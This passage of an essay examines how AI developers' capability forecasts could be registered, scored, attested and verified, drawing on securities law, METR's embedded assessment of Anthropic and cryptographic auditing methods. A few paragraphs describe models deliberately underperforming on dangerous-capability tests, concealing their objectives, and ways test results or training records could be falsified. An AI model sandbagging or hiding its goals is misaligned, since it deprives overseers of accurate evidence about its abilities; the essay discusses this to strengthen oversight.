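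A single result can be unlucky, so the average score over many forecasts matters more. If a developer makes ten forecasts with intervals 12 points wide and misses once, by 2 points, its average score is 16. A baseline with intervals 24 points wide that never misses averages 24. With three such misses, the developer would also average 24, no better than the baseline despite its inside knowledge. The register should also fix the baseline before the result is known, so that it can't choose one that makes a developer look good or bad.

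The score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but Chan points out that underestimating a model's abilities can be more harmful, because it may lead to the release of a dangerous model. If a regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, however, developers will learn to overestimate. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind forecasts, or penalising developers that repeatedly overestimate.

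Under the interval score, a heavier penalty has a predictable effect on forecasts. If the penalty for results above the interval is 40 per point instead of 20, a developer minimising its expected score will set the upper end so that the model has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of exceeding it, and the regulator can interpret it that way. But changing the penalty won't make a developer honest if it gains more from misleading investors or regulators than it loses from a bad score.

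### Training towards or away from a forecast

A developer can also make a forecast come true by changing the model. If an early version scores 60% and the forecast was 64% to 76%, the developer can train the model further on similar tasks, or choose whichever version scores 70%. Meeting the forecast this way doesn't show that the developer's scaling law works, though customers may not mind, since they still get a model that solves 70% of the tasks.

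Several rules make it harder for a developer to adjust a model to match its forecast. If the tester draws the tasks after training, the developer can't train on them. If the registry entry states the training method, extra training counts as an amendment. The developer can also register forecasts for several measures, because matching all of them at once is much harder than matching one. Chan adds that if the developer runs the final tests itself, somebody must check that it does not alter the results to fit its predictions.

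A developer that wants a model to look weak could forecast a low score on a dangerous skill, then elicit the skill poorly or train the model to fail the test, which would make the forecast look accurate. An outside tester with full access to the model would make this harder, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may deliberately underperform and that testers may not know every way to bring out an ability. Scher says that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Therefore, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of ability, even when both match their forecasts.

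### How many forecasts make a track record

It takes many scored forecasts to judge a developer's calibration. A regulator who treated three or more misses in ten as proof of bad forecasting would wrongly accuse about 7% of well-calibrated developers, meaning those whose 90% intervals contain the result 90% of the time. With ten such developers, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one is about 52%.

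Ten forecasts are also too few to identify bad forecasters reliably. If a developer's "90%" intervals contain the result only 70% of the time, the developer still has a 38% chance of missing at most two of the ten. With 50 forecasts and a limit of nine misses, a calibrated forecaster fails the test about 2% of the time, and the overconfident one passes about 4% of the time.

A developer that trains two models a year above the threshold would need 25 years to produce 50 forecasts at one per model. Forecasting ten benchmarks for each model shortens this to two and a half years, but the forecasts are not independent. If a model is stronger than its developer expected, it will probably score above several of the forecast intervals at once, so ten misses might reflect a single mistake. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related worry, that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous.

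Registering predictions for smaller runs as well would help, because developers train many of them and the results arrive within days or weeks. For a first blind test, Howe decided before training ten new models that the rule would pass if at least seven behaved as predicted. A large developer could do the same with runs at a thousandth of the size of its next model, then at a hundredth and a tenth, fixing the number of passes required at each size in advance. A good record on those runs would show that the developer forecasts well and reports its misses, but it would not rule out a new ability that appears only at full size.

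## How company profit forecasts are disclosed and attested

A register takes years to show which developers forecast well, and investors have to decide sooner. They face the same problem with profit forecasts, because managers know far more about a company than the people buying its shares do. Securities regulators have two main ways to make these forecasts more trustworthy before the results are known. Liability lets investors sue over misleading forecasts. Attestation is a signed statement by an independent professional about specified properties of someone else's claim, such as whether a company calculated its forecast correctly.

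### The American safe harbour

A company that fears a lawsuit whenever an honest forecast turns out wrong will stop publishing forecasts. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 tried to prevent this with a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which investors cannot successfully sue over a forward-looking statement. Such statements include projections of revenue and profit and management's plans for the company's products, so a forecast of what a new AI model will be able to do could qualify.

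The act protects a company that labels its forecast as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about the important factors that could change the result. Without those warnings, the act still protects the company unless the investor proves that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. Because warnings are enough on their own, several federal appeals courts have held that they protect even managers who did not believe the forecast.

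The warnings must be honest. In 2015, a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against the audio company Harman go ahead because the company's warnings left out an existing build-up of ageing stock. By the same reasoning, a developer would have weak protection if it warned that large training runs might depart from its forecast curve when one already had.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can still bring its own cases. It covers only companies that already file regular public reports, and it excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. In 2021, John Coates, then acting head of the SEC's corporation finance division, defended strict treatment of these offerings, arguing that public investors are seeing the company's business for the first time and have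 no record by which to judge its managers.

Buyers in an IPO can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead, and so make the company liable, if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. An AI developer that forecast a benchmark score in its prospectus but left out runs that did not support it might lose in court, even if its managers believed the forecast. Most American companies avoid this risk by keeping forecasts out of the prospectus.

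Legal protection seems to encourage disclosure. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared the forecasts of more than 500 technology and drug companies before and after the 1995 act. Companies, especially those at greatest risk of a lawsuit, published more forecasts in the first year after the act, and the forecasts did not become clearly less accurate. Other changes in the market during those years may explain part of the increase.

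Neither liability for forecasts nor legal protection for them forces a company to be specific. American courts usually dismiss claims over vague optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Meta's phrase for Muse Spark, "smooth, predictable gains", is therefore legally safer than "70%, with a 90% interval of 64% to 76%", although only the second forecast can be scored.

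### Projections in SPAC mergers

For some years, companies could publish forecasts while going public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) instead of holding an ordinary IPO. A SPAC is a kind of blank-cheque company, with no business of its own. It sells shares to the public, then looks for a private company to merge with, and the private company takes over its stock exchange listing. Because this was legally a merger, many lawyers advised that the 1995 act's safe harbour applied. The act excluded blank-cheque companies only if they issued penny stock, and SPACs raised too much money to meet that definition.

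Companies that merged with SPACs often published revenue projections for several years ahead, some while they had hardly any revenue. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) compared projections from investor presentations with later results. Only about 35% of the companies met or beat their projected revenue, while an unbiased forecaster would be expected to do so about half the time.

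Dambra, Even-Tov and George found in *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacrificed?* that more aggressive revenue forecasts attracted more trading by small investors and were followed by worse returns. The forecasts may not have caused all of those losses. SPACs typically sold shares at $10 but held much less cash per share by the time they merged, because they had paid fees and given shares to their founders. Many of the companies were also young and would have been hard to forecast by any method. The missed revenue targets are better evidence of over-optimism than the share prices, because the SPAC's costs do not affect the merged company's sales.

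A company's financial projections can depend on its technical claims. Before its SPAC merger, the space transport company Momentus told investors that it had successfully tested its propulsion system in space. Investors could not judge its revenue projections without knowing how that test had gone. In 2021 the SEC found that the only such test had failed to meet its main objectives. Momentus, the SPAC, and the SPAC's sponsor and chief executive agreed to pay penalties of about $8 million in total.

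In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that dropped the penny-stock condition, so the safe harbour no longer covers SPAC mergers. A company that publishes projections in such a merger now has to disclose who prepared them and why, the material assumptions behind them, what could change those assumptions, and whether the projections still reflect its management's view. The SEC also updated its guidance on projections for companies in general. Companies should separate projections based on their operating history from those that are not, and show the history at least as prominently as the projection.

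A developer that applied the same guidance to a capability chart would print its earlier forecasts and their results beside the new forecast, at the same size. It would also distinguish forecasts about abilities its small models already have from forecasts about abilities they lack.

### What developers have told investors

Anthropic is now a listed company. It set its share price at $83 and reported that the SEC had declared its registration effective on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it announced that the sale had closed, with a total of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at that price. The safe harbour did not cover the forecasts in the prospectus because this was an IPO. The SEC's permission also did not amount to verification, and Anthropic had to print on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the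 document.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that it might be unable to train competitive models if it could not secure enough compute or allocated it badly. It also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in AP's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity* that Anthropic expects this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

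These warnings are useful to investors and help protect the company if things go badly. None includes a measure, a figure and a date, so no later result could prove one wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve AI that improves AI. That claim depends on how capable future models will be, so a testable forecast is more valuable to a shareholder than more risk warnings.

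SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, said in its prospectus that it expected the next generation of its Grok model to reach "multiple trillions of parameters" and described this as a "step change" in intelligence, as quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). An inspector could check the number of parameters but not the step change, because SpaceX attached no test or score to it. Auditors sign a company's past accounts and do not vouch for predictions elsewhere in the prospectus, although the article calls the target part of the "audited annals" of SEC history.

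Filing a forecast with the SEC at least establishes its date. SpaceX cautions in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, that the information is incomplete and may change. The SEC's public database keeps each public version with its date, so anyone can see what a company changed. A capability forecast in such a document would have an independent timestamp, which OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 lacked.

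OpenAI's draft is not yet public. The company announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially and had not decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By late October, observers expected it to list in 2027, after SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, and Anthropic (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Until it lists, OpenAI has no safe harbour for a forecast such as Pachocki's prediction of "further transformative capabilities", although a court might well consider that phrase too vague to sue over. Anthropic is now a reporting company, so it can publish a capability forecast in a quarterly report, with suitable warnings, and receive the protection that it lacked in October.

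### Penalties for false claims about AI

American regulators have already acted against misleading claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had listed through a SPAC, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers completed the purchases.

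In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, challenged a measured score advertised by the company Workado, which said its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the agency, the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general-purpose text, little better than chance.

Each of these cases concerned what a product could do at the time, which investigators can establish from records, interviews with staff or tests. Punishing a developer for a wrong forecast is harder, because the forecast may have been honest. Investigators would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as an internal forecast that contradicted the published one or a failed run that it concealed. Such evidence is easier to find if an independent party has already inspected the developer's records.

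### What accountants sign

British takeovers provide the clearest example of how profit forecasts are inspected. When one company bids for another, the target's shareholders have to decide whether to sell, and a forecast of higher profits may persuade them to hold out for a better price. Rule 28 of the UK Takeover Code therefore requires two reports on most profit forecasts that a target publishes during a bid. The target's accountants report on how it compiled the forecast, and its financial adviser reports on how carefully the target prepared it.

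Accountants elsewhere follow the international standard ISAE 3400 or the US profession's standard for prospective financial information, AT-C 305. The signatories promise different things.

| Report | The calculation | The assumptions | The outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Rule 28, accountants | The company properly compiled the forecast on its stated assumptions and followed its usual accounting policies | No opinion | No opinion |
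| UK Rule 28, financial adviser | No separate opinion | The company prepared the forecast with due care and consideration | No opinion |
| ISAE 3400 | The company properly prepared the forecast on its assumptions | The accountant found nothing to suggest that they are an unreasonable basis | A warning that results are likely to differ |
| US examination | The presentation follows the profession's guidelines | They have suitable support and provide a reasonable basis | A warning that results will usually differ |

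Suppose a company forecasts a profit of £12 million on the assumption that it will sell a million machines, each for £12 more than it costs to make. The accountants check the multiplication and that the company counts costs as it did in its last accounts. If the company sells only 700,000 machines, its profit is £8.4 million, and the accountants' report is still correct even though the forecast was badly wrong.

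Such a report still has value because it rules out some ways of misleading people, such as quietly moving a cost into another year or using a formula that doesn't follow from the company's assumptions. The Takeover Code also requires directors to separate assumptions about things they can influence from those about things they can't, and it doesn't let them simply assume that their estimates are accurate. A developer following this rule would, for example, list its choice of training data separately from the assumption that a new data centre opens on time. It could not assume that "the scaling law continues to hold", which is what readers want to find out.

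Evidence on whether these reports improve forecasts is thinner than the evidence on SPACs. The most useful comparison comes from Canada, where in 1989 the accounting profession began requiring a full audit of forecasts in share prospectuses instead of a less demanding review. McConomy (1998), in *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared forecasts from before and after the change and found less over-optimism in the audited ones. The kinds of company that went public may also have changed, so the audits may not explain all of the improvement.

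An accountant's report doesn't guarantee that a forecast is accurate. *The Accuracy of Earnings Forecasts in IPO Prospectuses on the Kuala Lumpur Stock Exchange* (Jelic, Saadouni and Briston, 1998) covers 122 Malaysian companies whose profit forecasts had been reviewed by accountants. The average error, ignoring its direction, was still a little over 50%, and profits came in about a third above forecast on average. Managers who expect scrutiny may forecast low to be safe. That bias suits people buying shares, but it would be a problem in capability forecasts because regulators want early warning of dangerous abilities.

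### A statement for capability forecasts

An accountant's wording needs surprisingly few changes to fit a scaling curve. The draft below is for the invented register entry from earlier.

> We examined the developer's forecast, dated 1 March 2027, that its next model will solve 70% of the registered tasks at the first attempt, with a 90% interval of 64% to 76%. The developer is responsible for the forecast and for the assumptions in the annex. In our opinion, the developer correctly calculated the forecast from the 14 runs in the annex by the method stated there. We searched its training records for other runs of 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP that met the stated criteria and found two, which the developer excluded because of hardware faults. Including them would lower the forecast to 68%. We found nothing to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The forecast extends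 to 100 times the compute of the largest run, and we know of no record of accurate forecasts of this measure that far beyond the largest run. We give no opinion on whether the model will achieve the forecast score, and the result may differ materially from it.

The sentence about the excluded runs matters most, because readers can't learn from any published chart how much the exclusion changes the forecast. That number also gives them something more concrete than an argument about whether the exclusion was fair. If including the two runs lowers the forecast by 2 points, readers need not care much about the hardware faults, but if it lowers the forecast by 15, the whole forecast depends on those faults.

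To sign the statement, somebody would need to see a good deal of confidential material.

| What the signatory confirms | What the signatory needs to see |
|---|---|
| The list of runs is complete | Logs of every job on the training clusters, and bills for chips and electricity |
| The calculation is correct | The raw scores and the fitting code, to rerun from several starting points |
| The scores are comparable | The prompts, tools and token limits for each run |
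| The assumptions are reasonable | Plans for the data and training method, and a test of whether the smaller runs would have predicted the larger ones |
| The interval is honest | Every earlier forecast of the same kind, with its result |
| The date is genuine | The copy or hash that the register received |

Completeness is the hardest item to check, and accountants' standard approach is to start from a total that the company can't easily falsify. Suppose the logs and bills show that a cluster did 100,000 chip-days of work in six months, but the 16 known runs account for only 91,000. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation, the remaining 9,000 chip-days are enough for about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A hidden run of that size would fall within the range of the fitted curve, so the signatory would have to find out what the remaining chip-days were used for.

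This part of the job suits an accounting firm, but it takes an AI researcher to judge whether a change in training data makes small runs a poor guide to a large one. Splitting the work as Rule 28 does could solve this, with one signatory for the compilation and another for the care taken in preparing the forecast. METR's confidential assessment of Anthropic already involved something like the second role. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, who would be well placed to fill that role.

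Reviewers who sign would worry about being sued. For listed companies, the 1995 act already addresses this, because its definition of a forward-looking statement includes an outside reviewer's report on such a statement, if the company hired the reviewer. The greater danger is that a reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to refuse to sign. A register could reduce this pressure by assigning reviewers itself and publishing the names of any who withdraw.

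### Where the comparison with profits breaks down

A profit forecast can be firmly tested within about a year, once the company closes its books and an auditor checks them under common accounting standards. The error can then be measured in pounds or dollars. Preparing even past results takes time. Mowshowitz rejects the suspicion that Anthropic hid its third-quarter results by leaving them out of its October filing, arguing that 26 days was too short to prepare them to the standard a registration requires.

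Unlike profit, AI capabilities have no standard measure, because scores depend on elicitation and testers revise their tests. A developer could miss its forecast under one reasonable definition and meet it under another. Companies have similar freedom when they report "adjusted" profits that leave out inconvenient costs, but SEC guidance asks those that forecast such a figure to define it and identify the nearest standard measure. A developer forecasting a capability index would have no standard measure to identify.

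This weakens liability more than it weakens attestation. An investor needs an agreed result to prove that a forecast was false. But a signatory can confirm that the list of runs is complete and the arithmetic is right, regardless of the unit, as long as the forecast names its test, its elicitation and its tester in advance.

Common standards would not remove every problem. Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, found that managers who had forecast too much profit used their discretion over accounting to raise the profit they reported. An AI developer has more room to make its result match its forecast, because it can keep training a model until it reaches the forecast score.

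Capability forecasts can also extrapolate further than profit forecasts. A company forecasting this year's profit often already has several months of sales figures and last year's accounts for comparison, but a developer extrapolating to 100 times the compute has no finished model at that scale. An accountant who finds a company's assumptions reasonable relies on long experience of how businesses behave, and no AI evaluator has comparable experience of models that nobody has trained yet.

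Securities law also does not protect everyone whom a wrong capability forecast could harm. Investors sue when they have lost money, usually because a company made itself look better than it was. A developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may harm people who own no shares and have no claim under these rules. The damage could also be more than the company could pay for. Anthropic warned in its filing, as Nolan reports, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus setting out the risks to everybody else. If it included attested forecasts of dangerous abilities, the signatory would have to look for reasons the figures might be too low, whereas accountants checking a profit forecast mostly look for reasons it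 might be too high.

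## Inspecting confidential data without publishing it

Anyone who signs a statement about a capability forecast has to see the runs, data and scores behind it, which developers want to keep secret. The simplest solution is for a developer to give a few people access and limit what they can publish. Special hardware and cryptography can replace some of the trust this requires, but researchers have mostly demonstrated them on models much smaller than the leading ones.

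### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The study took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's results, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's own scores.

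METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

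Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Most of METR's best evidence was redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

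METR's right to disclose the redactions is valuable because readers would otherwise mistake the index for METR's whole case, though they still can't check what was redacted. METR published none of the forecasts it saw. If it kept a dated copy, it could compare them with the finished model and publish only the size of the errors. This would show readers how accurate Anthropic's forecasts were without revealing them.

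The inspection let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, and said that the estimate was more likely too high than too low and that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

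The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers of the public version could not know how close the estimate was. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

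### One chart, several trend lines

METR was allowed to publish a chart of index scores over time, including some for unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it several times with different trend lines and selections of models. The main question is how to treat Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. METR's trend line steepens in October 2025. dprkay instead drew a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a steeper line, and found that this also fits well. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the steeper line starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to start using the new model.

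Mowshowitz notes that one can argue from the publicly released models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models rule this out, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on scores that Anthropic could have withheld.

These readings lead to different forecasts for the next year. The steeper line on METR's chart rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the steeper line continues, the index will gain about 29 points. If dprkay's ratio of 1.63 is applied to the earlier rate, the gain will be about 25 points, and if there was a jump with no lasting acceleration, it will be about 15.

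dprkay also fitted the smaller Opus models separately and got 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Both trends can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the present rate, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. As with OpenAI's loss curve, each model's compute would help to decide between these readings. METR saw compute figures, but readers have only its assurance that compute did not grow faster than before.

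### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has since started a longer arrangement with embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive this access, that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and that Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now work inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions.

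OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

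Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI had answered the earlier criticism by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

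OpenAI's four assignments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none checks its capability forecasts. METR's assignment comes closest to providing what such a check would need. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An inspector could use the same checkpoints to score a forecast about that run.

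### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An inspector with excellent access can still depend on the developer. The table compares METR's 2026 assessment with Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free tokens | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
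| Who chooses the inspector? | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI agreed to the pilot and approves each member of staff |
| Who decides on access? | Anthropic could decline requests | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it refused |
| Who controls publication? | METR wrote the conclusions, and Anthropic could redact non-public information | Transluce writes the report, and OpenAI may request redactions |
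| Who receives an unredacted report? | No arrangement announced | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce is also barred from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule for capability forecasts would block the most useful check, since a forecast matters most before a model's release. A developer could also keep a bad forecast from the public by never releasing the model.

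Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails the independence test an accountant would have to meet. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can supervise a company with thousands of employees. METR's size matters less for forecasts, because checking one curve takes far fewer people than supervising a company.

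METR's record is some evidence against capture by AI developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the report's staff survey was weak evidence. METR also disclosed that a member of the 2026 team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

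The inspector's dependence on the developer's continued permission is harder to fix. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR could tell readers about this but could not insist on the check.

Funding may become a bigger problem as inspection grows. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), in which Anthropic also admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest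 in the industry's growth. If every large developer paid into a common fund and inspectors were assigned through a register, a developer would no longer have the power to reward a friendly inspector.

### Running a sealed test on a sealed model

Technical methods can reduce how much an inspector has to see. If a tester wants to keep its test secret and a developer wants to keep its model secret, they can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's owner can't read.

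1. The developer and the tester agree on a short program that loads the model, runs the test and outputs one score. Both read its code.
2. The processor loads the program, computes its hash, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the program the key to its encrypted model, and the tester sends the key to its encrypted test.
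4. The program decrypts both in protected memory, checks that the model's hash matches the registered one, and runs the test.
5. The processor signs the score, and the program deletes everything else.

If the hardware is sound, the signature proves that the agreed program got this score from this model on this test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The protection slows models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput loss of less than 10% for Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on protected processors, and a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

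Trusted execution environments are vulnerable to physical attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, can extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. A developer with such a key could sign a false score. Developers often control the servers they use, so the test should run in a data centre that neither the developer nor the verifier controls.

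### Proving a score without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment that fixes the model's parameters, as a hash would, then runs the test and expresses every step of the calculation as an equation. Software combines the equations into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere only if every equation holds. The verifier picks a random point, and the developer proves that the polynomial is zero there without revealing the numbers used in the calculation.

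Checking one point is enough because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is zero at no more than d points. If d is a trillion (10¹²) and the verifier picks one of 10⁷⁶ points at random, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁴. Real systems use several such checks.

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a 13-billion-parameter model's full calculation over 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The same chip could run the model normally over that text in about half a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. A test of a million tokens would need 489 proofs, or about 122 hours on one chip. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved a calculation by the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds.

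A developer could feasibly prove a loss figure for a medium-sized model. But the proof covers only the model the developer committed to, which might not be the one it sells. It also doesn't show how much compute or which data the developer used in training.

### Records of a training run

To check a developer's claims about a training run, an inspector needs a record that the developer can't rewrite later. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs the code, the random settings and the order of the training data. It sends a hash of each item to the register as training proceeds. The inspector later reruns randomly chosen segments between checkpoints and compares the results with the record. A match shows that the logged data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. The rerun also shows how many operations the segment took, and adding up the operations across segments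 gives the training compute.

Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 100. Rerunning 28 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. But if the developer falsified only one, perhaps to hide a brief period of training on test questions, the chance is 2.8%. The reruns also take a lot of compute. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, rerunning 28 segments takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than Marin used to train its 535-billion-parameter model.

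Exact reruns are difficult because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and the small discrepancies grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled the rounding and reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of the additions instead. If two parties still disagree, a referee compares their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. In a run of a million steps, the referee can find the first disputed step in about 20 comparisons, and then needs to recompute only one operation within it.

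Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist but are far from practical for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

### Checking one loss forecast

A verifier can combine these methods to check a single forecast. The hypothetical developer from earlier has 14 small runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP and wants to forecast the loss of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

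1. An outside tester collects 10 megabytes of unpublished code, encrypts it and sends its hash to the register. The developer never sees the code, so it can't train on it.
2. The developer submits its 14 small models to an agreed program on protected hardware at a neutral site. The program returns each model's loss in bits per byte.
3. The inspector compares the list of runs with the logs and bills for the developer's clusters, then refits the curve from several starting points. The curve predicts 0.253 bits per byte, with a 90% interval of 0.245 to 0.260. For a model whose tokens average four bytes, this is a loss of 0.70, give or take 0.02.
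4. Before the large run has used 1% of its compute, the developer sends the register a hash of the forecast and the planned compute.
5. During the run, the developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. It sends the register a hash of each one, and of the data used since the last, on the same day.
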